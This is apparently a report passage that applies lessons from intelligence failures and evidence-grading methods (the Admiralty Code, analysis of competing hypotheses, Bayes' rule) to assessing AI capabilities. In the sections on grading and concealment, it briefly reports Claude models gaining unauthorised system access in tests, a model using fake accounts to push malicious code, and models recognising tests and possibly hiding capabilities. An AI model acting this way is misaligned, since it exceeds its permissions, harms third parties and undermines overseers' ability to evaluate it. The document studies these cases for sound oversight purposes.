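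A more basic problem was how analysts projected hundreds of missiles from a few tests. Smith (1969), who helped produce the estimates and defends them in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, recalls that the main basis was probably American experts' opinion of how many missiles a country could build in a given time after a successful test. This gave only an upper limit, so the agencies also had to assume what Soviet leaders wanted. They assumed a large force as soon as practicable, but continued testing was also consistent with a small initial deployment. The agencies later concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs and wait for a better model.

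The analysts also disagreed about how to interpret the lack of evidence. By April 1960 they had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the known test range. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, calculated from American experience that a large programme would need up to 500,000 construction workers, who would have been hard to miss. The Air Force thought the agencies were looking in too few places. In the August 1960 estimate, the Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the evidence was negative and that rejecting it led to "unrealistic over-estimation". He was right about the missiles, but the Air Force had a point, because a failed search is weak evidence when most of the country remains unsearched.

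Satellites made the search possible. In August 1960, the first successful Corona satellite mission brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. By September 1961, the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the most likely deployment areas, and many suspected sites had turned out to be empty. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, had also reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. In *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), most agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. In *Of myths and missiles*, Day dates the definitive proof to a satellite mission later that year.

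The same agencies, using much the same methods, went from badly wrong to nearly right in about a year. Their new range for mid-1963 included the true number. They improved because they had better evidence, which suggests that access to AI models and their developers' records may matter more than any improvement in how analysts reason.

Smith denied that Khrushchev's boasts had fooled the agencies, but according to Bird and Bird, two CIA papers in 1959 accepted as fact the Soviet claim to be mass-producing missiles. Khrushchev had told his son that what mattered was whether Americans believed in the country's power, not how many missiles it had.

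### India's nuclear tests, 1998

India had not tested a nuclear device since 1974. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which took power in March 1998, had told voters it would make India openly nuclear-armed. American satellites watched the test site at Pokhran. In 1995 they had photographed preparations for a test, and American diplomats had used the evidence to press the government then in power not to go ahead.

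In the spring of 1998, US intelligence agencies gave no warning that India was about to test nuclear weapons. Indian officials had told the Americans that the new government would review its nuclear policy first, and analysts doubted that it would risk the sanctions that would follow a test. But the prime minister had approved tests soon after taking office. India announced three explosions on 11 May and two more on 13 May. By Langan Riekhof and Lin's count, this made India the sixth country to demonstrate nuclear weapons publicly.

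US intelligence agencies failed to foresee India's 1998 nuclear tests partly because India hid the preparations. An American protest over earlier preparations in 1995 had shown Indian engineers what satellites could see, so in 1998 they did much of the work at night and returned equipment to its usual place by morning. The agencies were also not looking very hard, because they did not expect a test.

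CIA director George Tenet asked retired admiral David Jeremiah to review what had gone wrong. Jeremiah reported in June 1998 that both intelligence officials and policymakers had assumed the BJP would behave as Americans would. American leaders often quietly drop risky campaign promises, and the economic cost of a test seemed a good reason to drop this one. Analysts call this mistake mirror-imaging. Jeremiah recommended bringing in outside experts to challenge such assumptions. He also found that the agencies were collecting more photographs than their staff could examine.

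The agencies had made a related mistake in September 1962, when they judged that the Soviet Union would probably not put missiles in Cuba. According to Smith, they thought doing so would be out of character and likely to end in disaster for the Soviet Union. Reasoning from one's own experience can still be sound. Inlow's comparison with American missile construction was sound because any country needs workers and concrete to build launch sites, whereas governments differ much more in the risks they will take.

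Mirror-imaging can also affect judgements about AI models. If a person fails at an easy task, we usually assume that they would fail at a harder one of the same kind. This assumption is much less reliable for a model, as GPT-5's uneven results on tasks of similar length show.

### Iraq's weapons, 2002

After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors dismantled most of Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. The inspectors left in 1998, and from then on American intelligence agencies had very few sources inside the country. The agencies knew that Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons and had deceived and obstructed the inspectors.

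US intelligence agencies wrote in an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq "has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs", and most of them judged that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. As Langan Riekhof and Lin recall, American forces found no evidence of such programmes after the 2003 invasion. In March 2005, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgements about these weapons.

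The nuclear judgement relied heavily on Iraq's attempts to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA and most other agencies concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which had the government's leading centrifuge experts, thought they were more likely to be for artillery rockets. The Silberman–Robb commission agreed with the Energy Department, and noted that the tubes matched those in a rocket Iraq already had. The agencies recorded the dissent in their estimate, but the majority gave the experts' view too little weight.

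The claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons came almost entirely from an Iraqi engineer in Germany, whom American officials code-named Curveball. German intelligence officers questioned him and passed on his reports, but would not give the Americans proper access to him. He had invented the story. The agencies believed that other sources confirmed it, but analysts used a report from one of those sources even though the Defense Intelligence Agency had warned that the source was a fabricator.

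The agencies based their judgement about chemical weapons partly on satellite photographs that seemed to show growing activity at suspected sites. The commission found that some of the apparent growth may have come from photographing the sites more often. Reports of dangerous behaviour by AI models can mislead in the same way, because they will increase if more people test the models, even if the models don't change.

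On Iraq, collection and analysis both failed. The agencies had little good evidence, and they did not tell policymakers how little. The commission found no sign that political pressure had changed the agencies' judgements, but it had no authority to examine how policymakers used those judgements.

### Kinds of error

The Soviet bomb and India's nuclear tests came sooner than the agencies expected. Soviet missiles came later and in smaller numbers than expected, and Iraq's weapons did not exist. The agencies were right about Sputnik, but their warning did little good. Analysts cannot know in advance whether an estimate will prove too early, too late, or right but unheeded, but they can check whether the whole judgement depends on a single assumption and whether they have counted one source as several.

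In four of the five cases, the estimate rested mainly on one assumption: that the Soviet Union lacked uranium, that it wanted a large missile force quickly, that the BJP would be cautious, or that Saddam Hussein was hiding weapons. Stating the assumption was not enough to prevent the error. The CIA's analysts set out their assumptions about the Soviet bomb in 1946 and warned that such long-range estimates were at best "educated guesswork", but they still let the assumption about uranium determine which evidence they believed. Analysts often left assumptions about intentions unstated, according to *Watching the Bear*, the CIA's study of its analysis of the Soviet Union.

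Analysts can test an estimate by working out what it would be if its main assumption were false. Without the ore figure, the CIA's calculations in 1947 would have led it to conclude that the Soviet Union was building two large reactors. The analysts had already done those calculations, so the test would have taken no extra work.

Curveball is the best-known case of analysts counting one source as several, but repetition can have the same effect. The Silberman–Robb commission found that the president's daily briefings on Iraq had returned to the same few sources so often that they seemed to be many. An earlier example is the "bomber gap" of 1955 to 1957. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* describes a Soviet air display in 1955 at which the same ten bombers apparently flew past more than once in different formations. Observers concluded that there were at least 20, and that the whole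 fleet might number 40 because some aircraft are always under repair. For more than two years after that, the agencies overestimated how many heavy bombers the Soviet Union was building.

In the invented example, the official may soon read about the developer's month-long projects in several newspapers, an investor's letter and posts by the company's staff. If all of these are based on the company's announcement, the analyst still has only one source. The analyst also still needs to test the assumption that the projects resemble ordinary software work.

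### What the famous failures leave out

Four of these five cases are famous because the agencies got something important wrong. Governments rarely order an inquiry into an estimate that proved correct. Smith observed that senior officials seldom commented on estimates as a whole, and that their strongest comments on particular estimates were almost always critical, because an important mistake attracts more attention than a success.

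Smith was replying to a senator who had listed the agencies' failures. He listed Soviet weapons that the agencies had forecast, including jet bombers, anti-aircraft missiles and a new class of nuclear submarine. He concluded that estimates had given advance notice of every important new Soviet weapon that appeared in the previous 15 to 20 years. He added that when the agencies got the dates wrong, they had usually expected the weapon too early.

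Smith's list is a useful corrective, but he chose the examples himself and was defending his own office. Some of his evidence weakens his case. In 1954 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have an ICBM ready for production in about 1963, or in 1960 at the earliest, and it had a working one in 1960. In March 1953 they thought it might test a hydrogen bomb by mid-1955. On 18 August 1953 they warned that a test could come at any time, but it had already taken place six days earlier. Neither the senator's list nor Smith's shows how often the agencies were right.

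Analysts can also overcorrect for a past failure and make the opposite mistake. After the 1991 war, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was much further advanced than American agencies had believed. According to the Silberman–Robb commission, this experience helped shape the mistaken judgements of 2002. Analysts had come to demand proof that Iraq did not have such weapons, and they took a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding them well.

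Estimates of Soviet missiles may have followed the pattern that the commission found with Iraq. After the overestimates of 1957 to 1961, the agencies underestimated how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would build later in the 1960s. Smith accepted criticism of those later estimates as just. In 1976 the government set up "Team B", a panel that reviewed the evidence and took a darker view of Soviet aims, and its conclusions influenced later estimates, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008). This sequence does not prove that each error caused the next.

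Analysts of AI could overcorrect too, by accepting every bold claim. The experts' record of underestimating the pace of progress is a reason to discount their doubts, but it is not evidence that a particular developer's claim is true.

### Mistaken beliefs and arms races

Estimates of a rival's progress can also affect how fast both sides move. In 2022 Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risks, argued that false beliefs about a rival had driven two American arms races. Physicists pressed for an atomic bomb during the Second World War because they feared Germany would build one first, but Germany decided against a full-scale project in June 1942. In the late 1950s the United States rushed to build ICBMs because it feared a missile gap, although the Soviet Union had decided against an early build-up.

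Belfield thinks the first race may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, and the second brought ICBMs forward by about five years. He fears that people who worry about dangerous AI could one day support a crash programme to build it because they mistakenly believe a rival, most likely China, is about to build it first. He therefore advises them to make sure they are really in a race, to be careful when others insist on secrecy, and not to give up their influence as experts too easily.

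False beliefs about rivals helped to start both the atomic bomb race and the missile race, but other motives kept them going. President Roosevelt approved the American bomb project in October 1941, eight months before Germany decided against a large-scale effort of its own, so the fear of a German bomb was reasonable at the time. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had good evidence that Germany had no bomb, but the Americans carried on. The United States also kept enlarging its missile force after the supposed missile gap disappeared in 1961. The Americans made the opposite mistake about the Soviet bomb, which came years earlier than they expected.

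Present-day AI differs from both cases because the competition is hard to dismiss as imaginary. Outsiders can test China's best open-weight models, which are only months behind the best closed ones. AI companies also compete for customers and investors, so they would have reasons to hurry even without a foreign rival.

These differences weaken the comparison without answering Belfield's main question. The Soviet Union could build ICBMs in 1960, but the Americans were wrong about how many it had chosen to build. Tests of Chinese models likewise show what Chinese developers can do, but not whether their government is planning a crash programme. To judge that, analysts would need evidence about budgets, computing capacity and official decisions, and would have to allow for the possibility that the other side wants to appear more advanced than it is.

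## Collecting and grading evidence about a model

Intelligence agencies grade incoming reports by judging how far to trust the source and, separately, how likely the statement is to be true. The grades are meant to make analysts less likely to reject strong evidence or accept false reports. In 1947 the CIA's analysts rejected strong evidence about Soviet reactors because it conflicted with a weak figure for uranium ore. In 2002 American agencies believed an informant code-named Curveball, who had invented his story.

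### The two-part scale

The best-known grading system is the Admiralty Code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War and NATO still uses. Each report gets a letter for its source and a number for its content.

| Letter | How reliable the source is | Number | How credible the statement is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually | 2 | Probably true |
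| C | Fairly | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

The letter depends mostly on the source's record. E is the worst grade, and F is for a new source with no record yet. The number depends on how well the statement fits what analysts already know and whether a separate source confirms it. A confirmed statement from a source with a bad record is therefore graded E1, and an improbable statement from a trusted source is graded A5.

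People find it hard to keep the two grades independent. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) describe a 1968 study in which graders mostly gave matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3, and a 1978 study which suggested that graders use the source's reputation to decide whether the statement is true. This defeats much of the purpose of having a second grade, which is to catch the occasional bad report from a good source.

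People also interpret the grades inconsistently. In a 1975 experiment, US Army captains compared pairs of camps and chose the one more likely to be attacked, based only on the grades of the reports about each. They then gave a probability for each combination of grades. In a third of cases, the probabilities did not support the earlier choice, and the vast majority of the captains were inconsistent at least some of the time.

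Kelly and colleagues ran experiments with 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public. Both groups rated a report more highly when either grade was better, so the code does convey some information. When the grades conflicted, the analysts thought an E1 report was more likely to be accurate than an A5 report, but they rated the A5 report as more trustworthy. Only 62% of the analysts said they were familiar with the scales.

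An earlier experiment found that analysts were less consistent from one occasion to the next when a report's two grades conflicted. Kelly and colleagues measured consistency differently and found that their analysts were least consistent when the grades agreed. They suspect that the earlier experiment's scoring formula produced its result. None of these studies tested whether grading makes estimates more accurate, which matters most to someone deciding whether to adopt the code.

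### Describing sources in words

American analysts also have to describe their sources in words, which can convey much more than a grade such as B2. For these descriptions, ODNI lists the source's access, motives, possible bias and expertise, how complete and how old the information is, and the technical details of how the agency collected it. ODNI also strongly encourages a source summary statement, which assesses the strengths and weaknesses of all the sources together and identifies the most important ones.

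Evidence about AI capabilities goes out of date quickly. If the length of the tasks that leading models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year. A test result that was accurate a year ago may therefore be a poor guide to current models.

METR already publishes something similar to a source summary. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, begins by stating that, except where noted, the companies withheld nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR's autumn study of Anthropic, from which the company removed most of the best evidence, includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. The table shows readers how much evidence is missing, though they cannot weigh it without seeing it.

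### Circular reporting

The top credibility grade requires confirmation by other sources, so an analyst has to check that those sources are independent. In circular reporting, several reports seem to confirm one another but all trace back to one origin. Checking for this is simple but can take a lot of work. The analyst asks how each reporter learned of the event, traces the report back to whoever first observed it, and counts the origins instead of the reports.

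Counting repeated reports as independent evidence can make an analyst overconfident in a claim. Suppose an analyst thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that each report is twice as likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. Three independent reports raise the odds from 1:1 to 8:1, a probability of 89%. If two of the reports repeat the first, the odds rise only to 2:1, or 67%.

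Different pieces of evidence about an AI model often come partly from the same source. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR assessed how well the model could do AI research. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) discloses that the assessment relied mainly on METR's earlier work and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could also edit the text, although METR approved the final version. An analyst who treated Anthropic's scores and METR's assessment as two independent sources would count the scores twice. The few tests METR ran itself are separate evidence, though.

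Even when reports are accurate, the events they describe can share a cause. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. One outside partner built all four tests, and a configuration error connected them to the internet, although Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access. Four incidents from unrelated tests would be stronger evidence about how models behave elsewhere.

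### Kinds of evidence about capability

Developers know the most about their models and are often the only source on unreleased ones. Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its most capable model in mid-July was "Model 2", which it used only internally and considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Developers want customers and investors to think highly of their models, but they may also want to play down a dangerous capability that would oblige them to add safeguards. An analyst therefore has to work out, for each claim, whether the developer would benefit from overstating or understating the capability. The claims can also be too vague to grade. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, considers most company statements about the risk of losing control of AI too imprecise to verify or disprove.

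Outside evaluators have less reason than the developer to flatter a model, and they can write tasks the developer has never seen. But they need the developer's permission and often have little time. METR, for example, had ten working days with Mythos 5.1. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not independent enough to oversee Anthropic. Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. A source description should mention both facts, though neither shows that a particular measurement is wrong.

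Others can check some of METR's measurements. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the time horizons, allowing for errors in the human completion times, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a plausible systematic error in the human times would make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If the measured horizon were one working week, the true horizon could be about two days or more than two weeks. METR's results are therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of how long a task a given model can handle.

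Incidents and usage data show what models do outside tests. An incident can reveal a capability that nobody had thought to test, while usage data show whether people rely on a model for real work. Companies hold most of this information and choose what to release, so published usage figures tend to be flattering. Incident reports are often unflattering, so an analyst can usually trust a company's account of its own mistake more than its account of a success, though the company may still leave out the worst details.

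Published papers describe how researchers obtained a result, and sometimes include something that readers can check. Mathematicians can verify a proof without relying much on its source, but the source's reliability matters to the claim that a model found the proof without help, because the finished proof doesn't show who contributed what. Researchers gain reputation from striking results, and their employers have reasons to leave out methods that would help competitors. Cotra finds that AI companies' papers and safety reports generally lack practical detail that would make them more useful to other companies.

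Chips and data centres are expensive and hard to hide, so outsiders can estimate a developer's computing capacity from satellite photographs, planning documents and sales records. But the total doesn't show how much of that capacity goes to one model. A company may also exaggerate its capacity when raising money, or hide it when evading export controls.

Users' reports cover kinds of work that evaluators never think to test. They are also a biased sample, because people post about remarkable successes and failures more than ordinary results. Users seldom know how much compute the model used or whether the developer had recently changed it. Some are customers with a discount or early access that they don't want to lose.

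### What outsiders can see

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines how much people outside AI companies could learn about AI systems. Bollinger and colleagues did the study for a taskforce at Arcadia Impact, an AI governance organisation, and interviewed 14 practitioners in fields such as cybersecurity, nuclear non-proliferation and human rights investigation. They identified 12 observable traces and rated each for how feasible it is to collect and how valuable it would be. Because the study is about AI systems operating outside human control, the ratings apply only loosely to capability. The table shows six of the traces.

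| Trace | Feasibility | Value for detecting loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations shared by users that show manipulative or disobedient behaviour | High | High |
| Work far more thorough than the task needs, or skill out of proportion to the goal | High | High |
| Network traffic to the companies that run models | Medium | High |
| Procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings | High | Medium |
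| Activity in public code repositories | High | Medium |
| Continuous activity at a pace no human could keep up | Medium | Low |

Only the first two traces rated high on both counts. Shared conversations could also help in judging capability, since they record what a model did for a real user. Code repositories could show how large a program people are building with AI, but not how often they had to step in. Bollinger and colleagues gave the lowest value to activity at an inhuman pace because it is easy to mimic, which would also make it poor evidence of skill.

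Bollinger and colleagues conclude that detecting loss of control from public evidence is partly feasible, but that such evidence can only complement closed sources. Companies own much of the most informative evidence, such as records of what their models did. The ratings are judgements informed by the interviews, and nobody has tested them on a real loss of control because nobody has confirmed one. Public evidence is even scarcer for an unreleased model because hardly anyone outside the company uses it.

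### How access changes a judgement

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims that people did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. That version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, which led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

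Jurkovic and colleagues nevertheless agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because Anthropic's safeguards or training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but the reviewers say it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

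Someone who read only the public version might have reached the same conclusion for a worse reason. Good monitoring might keep the risk low as models improve, but a conclusion based on limited capabilities weakens with every new model.

Access also changed how METR saw Anthropic's claims about the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of what the company wrote in August. Publicly, Anthropic described a large speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a doubling. In the private report, its central estimate was only slightly below a doubling, and it considered a higher figure than two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed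 that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In both cases the private material was less reassuring than the public text. Two cases from one company don't establish a general rule, and a company may withhold evidence for ordinary commercial reasons. But an analyst with only the public version should not assume that the missing parts would support it. Even good access can leave gaps. Brinsa notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models during this work, so it based its conclusions about them on records and interviews.

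### Concealment and failed tests

Intelligence analysts distinguish denial, which is hiding true evidence, from deception, which is supplying false evidence. India was mainly practicing denial when it worked at night to prepare its 1998 nuclear tests. Most secrecy in AI is ordinary commercial secrecy, and outsiders can badly misjudge a model even if nobody is trying to fool them.

The simplest way to conceal a capability is not to release the model. A developer can also test a model with poor tools, few attempts or little compute, and publish the low score. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether this weak elicitation was deliberate or careless.

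A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer Claude models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says the institute and Anthropic disagreed about whether this was due to better training or greater awareness of being tested. The dispute is about what models are inclined to do, but a model that recognises a test could also hide what it is able to do.

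Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and may have stronger hidden capabilities. In a March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed mainly about test recognition, because it could weaken the results Anthropic relied on.

A failed test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability unless the testers tried hard to elicit it. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has the ability, and a model without it would always fail. If a model with the ability would fail half the time because of weak elicitation, one failure lowers that probability only to 33%. If the testers were so thorough that a capable model would fail one time in ten, a failure lowers it to 9%. A report of a failed test is therefore difficult to grade unless it describes how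 thoroughly the testers tried to elicit the ability.

Tests can also be too easy to find a model's limit. In June 2026, METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities. According to METR's *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the results did not provide one, and METR would have needed more hard tasks to get it. From all the evidence it had, METR still judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

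Finding no evidence of a capability is slightly more likely if the capability does not exist than if someone is hiding it, because people who hide things sometimes slip up. So although failed tests cannot rule out a hidden capability, a lack of evidence is not a sign of one. American analysts treated it as a sign of concealment in Iraq.

Finding nothing is stronger evidence after a thorough search, as it was in the hunt for Soviet missile sites. Anthropic found the first three of its four incidents by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 test records. While assembling records for METR, it realised that this search had missed some relevant tests, and it found the fourth incident among them. It then searched about 481 million records for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged records, and found no other incidents as serious. The second search is much better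 evidence that there were no more, though Anthropic was still searching its own records with its own model.

In its June progress report, METR (2026) includes "noteworthy absences of evidence" among its evidence about capabilities. To use an absence as evidence, an analyst has to work out who would have noticed the capability if it existed. If a cheap public model could complete month-long software projects without help, many customers would notice within a few months. But when only a developer's staff use the model, a lack of public reports is very weak evidence that it doesn't have the capability.

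### Grading the evidence in the invented example

Suppose the analyst studying the developer's claim about month-long software projects now has three items of evidence: the claim itself, an outside test and reports from three customers with early access.

In this example, the developer has made similar claims about two earlier models. Outsiders later found both broadly accurate, although customers got somewhat weaker results than the company had reported, so the analyst grades the source C. The claim fits the trend in task lengths, and according to METR's progress report, current agents can already recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, which would take people weeks. But "completes" and "without human help" are undefined, so the analyst gives the claim a 3.

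An outside evaluator with a good record then tests the model on ten software projects. The evaluator wrote them after the model's training ended and kept them private, which rules out contamination. Experienced engineers estimate that each would take one person about a month. The model finishes six. With so few projects, its true success rate on work of this kind could plausibly be from about 30% to 80%. The four failures are weak evidence that the model can't do those projects, because the evaluator had only two weeks to set up its tools.

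The analyst grades this result B2, but only for the narrower claim that the model can complete some month-long projects without help when given a full specification. This claim doesn't get a 1 because the model ran on the developer's servers, and the evaluator had to take the company's word that no employee intervened. The developer's broader claim stays at 3 because the test did not include projects with vague or changing requirements.

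The analyst asks each of the three customers how it knows what it reported. Two are describing the same demonstration by the developer's staff, so their reports are not separate confirmations. The third used the model to convert its payroll software to another programming language, a job for which it had budgeted a month. The model finished, but the customer's engineers corrected it twice. This customer has no record as a source, so the analyst grades its report F3.

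| Evidence | What the source saw | Interest in the claim | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's claim | Its own tests, on projects it chose | Sales and investment | C3 |
| Outside test | Ten new private projects | Needs the developer's permission for future tests | B2, for the narrower statement |
| Customers 1 and 2 | The developer's demonstration | Early access | None: part of the developer's claim |
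| Customer 3 | One project of its own, with two corrections | Early access | F3 |

The five reports come from only three sources. Of these, only the evaluator tested the model on several projects without relying on the developer's choice of tasks. In the source summary, the analyst would tell the official that the estimate depends mainly on the evaluator's test, and that the one customer with first-hand experience had to help the model.

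## Testing rival explanations of the same evidence

After grading a report, an analyst still has to work out what explains the evidence in it. In the invented example, the developer's model may have finished six of the outside evaluator's ten projects because it is as capable as the developer claims, or because employees secretly helped it.

Intelligence agencies teach structured analytic techniques, which are written, step-by-step procedures meant to expose assumptions and alternatives. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) reports that a 2004 US law made such techniques compulsory and that most training programmes now include them. The two most relevant to testing rival explanations are the key assumptions check and analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH).

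### The key assumptions check

In a key assumptions check, the analyst writes down the current conclusion and lists everything that must be true for it to hold, including things that seem too obvious to mention. For each item, the analyst asks why anyone should believe it, whether it has stopped being true, and how the conclusion would change if it were false. The key assumptions are the ones that could overturn the conclusion if they were false. The analyst looks for more evidence about these and names them in the estimate if doubt remains.

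Suppose the analyst concludes that the model can complete a wide range of month-long projects without help. This assumes that the ten test projects resemble other software work, that a skilled person would need about a month for each, and that nobody at the developer intervened. If the engineers overestimated the human times by a factor of 2.3, the projects were closer to two weeks long. The analyst would then have to shorten the project length in the conclusion, but the model would still be impressive. If employees intervened, the test would show very little, and the analyst has only the company's word that they did not. The analyst should therefore check that assumption first.

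### Analysis of competing hypotheses, step by step

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, developed ACH for a set of particularly difficult problems. He described it in the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a book based mostly on articles he wrote between 1978 and 1986. He thought that most analysts start with the answer they suspect is right, look for evidence that supports it, and stop when they have found enough. They often fail to notice that the same evidence supports other answers just as well. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out eight steps that make the analyst compare all the answers at once:

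1. List the possible explanations, with help from colleagues who see the problem differently.
2. List the important evidence and arguments, including assumptions and anything that ought to be there but is missing.
3. Draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Reconsider the hypotheses, and remove evidence that does not help to choose between them.
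5. Compare the hypotheses by looking for evidence against each. The one with the least against it is probably the most likely.
6. Work out how the conclusion would change if the few most important pieces of evidence were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the favourite.
8. Name future events that would be a reason to change the conclusion.

Heuer considered the third step perhaps the most important, because the analyst then judges diagnosticity, meaning how strongly a piece of evidence separates one explanation from another. He gave the example of a patient's high temperature, which is good evidence that the patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness, because many illnesses cause a fever.

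The later steps can't help if the right explanation is missing from the list. Heuer therefore warns analysts not to drop an explanation merely because they have no evidence for it. They should first have evidence against it, or at least have searched properly and found nothing. Deception is his main example, because a well-planned deception leaves few signs. He argues that an analyst using ACH in 1998 would certainly have considered whether India was secretly preparing nuclear tests. That is plausible, but Heuer wrote it after the tests, when the right hypothesis was easy to think of.

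In the invented example, the analyst considers four explanations for the developer's claim. The model may have a real general capability. It may have improved only at tasks like those it was trained on. People may have secretly done part of the work. Or the model may usually fail, and the developer may have reported only its successes.

| Evidence | General capability | Gain on familiar tasks | Hidden human help | Selective reporting |
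|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's announcement | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Demonstration seen by two customers | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Outside test: six of ten new projects finished | Consistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Very inconsistent |
| Third customer's project: two corrections needed | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |

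The analyst can remove the first two rows, because a developer could make an announcement and stage a good demonstration under any of the four explanations. In the version of ACH that agencies now teach, an analyst gives an explanation one minus point for each inconsistent piece of evidence and two for each very inconsistent one, and ignores consistent evidence. Selective reporting gets two minus points and comes last. The other three explanations get one each, so they tie.

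This way of counting discards much of what the analyst knows. Mandel and colleagues describe a hypothesis that fits four pieces of evidence very well and one very badly, and a rival that has almost no evidence for it and only slight evidence against it. An analyst who followed the rule would prefer the rival. Heuer justified the emphasis on contrary evidence by comparison with science, where a single contrary observation may refute a theory that no number of supporting ones can prove. Mandel and colleagues reply that this is true of universal claims such as "all swans are white", while most intelligence questions concern particular cases that one observation can seldom settle. The two corrections, for example, make general capability less likely but do not rule it out. Heuer did call the count only a rough ranking, and he insisted that analysts make the decision themselves rather than rely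 on the table.

### Bayes' rule

Heuer also suggested a numerical version, in which the analyst asks how probable each piece of evidence would be if a given hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, combines those numbers with how probable each hypothesis seemed beforehand:

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) ÷ the sum of P(H) × P(E given H) over all the hypotheses

Here H is a hypothesis and E is the evidence. P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the analyst considers the evidence. Statisticians call P(E given H) a likelihood, which can cause confusion because intelligence analysts use that word for the probability of an event.

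Diagnosticity is then the ratio of the evidence's probability under one hypothesis to its probability under another. If a test result is seven times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second, it multiplies the odds in favor of the first by seven. If it is equally probable under both, the ratio is one and the odds stay the same. Analysts using analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) remove such evidence in the fourth step.

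### The calculation for the invented example

Before considering the outside test, the analyst assigns a probability of 0.40 to general capability, 0.30 to gain on familiar tasks, 0.20 to hidden human help and 0.10 to selective reporting. These priors are judgements informed by the trend in AI progress and the developer's record.

The analyst then estimates how likely the outside result would be under each explanation. A generally capable model would quite likely do this well, so the analyst chooses 0.7. A model that had improved only at familiar tasks would probably do worse on new private projects, so the analyst chooses 0.2. Hidden help from employees gets 0.3, because they could have intervened but would have had to do a lot of work without the evaluator noticing. Selective reporting gets 0.1, because a model that usually fails would rarely finish six projects out of ten.

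The analyst treats the model's two failures as a single piece of evidence because both came from the third customer's project. The analyst estimates the probability of seeing them at 0.3 if the model is generally capable and 0.7 under each of the other three explanations.

| | General capability | Gain on familiar tasks | Hidden human help | Selective reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
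| Probability of the test result if true | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
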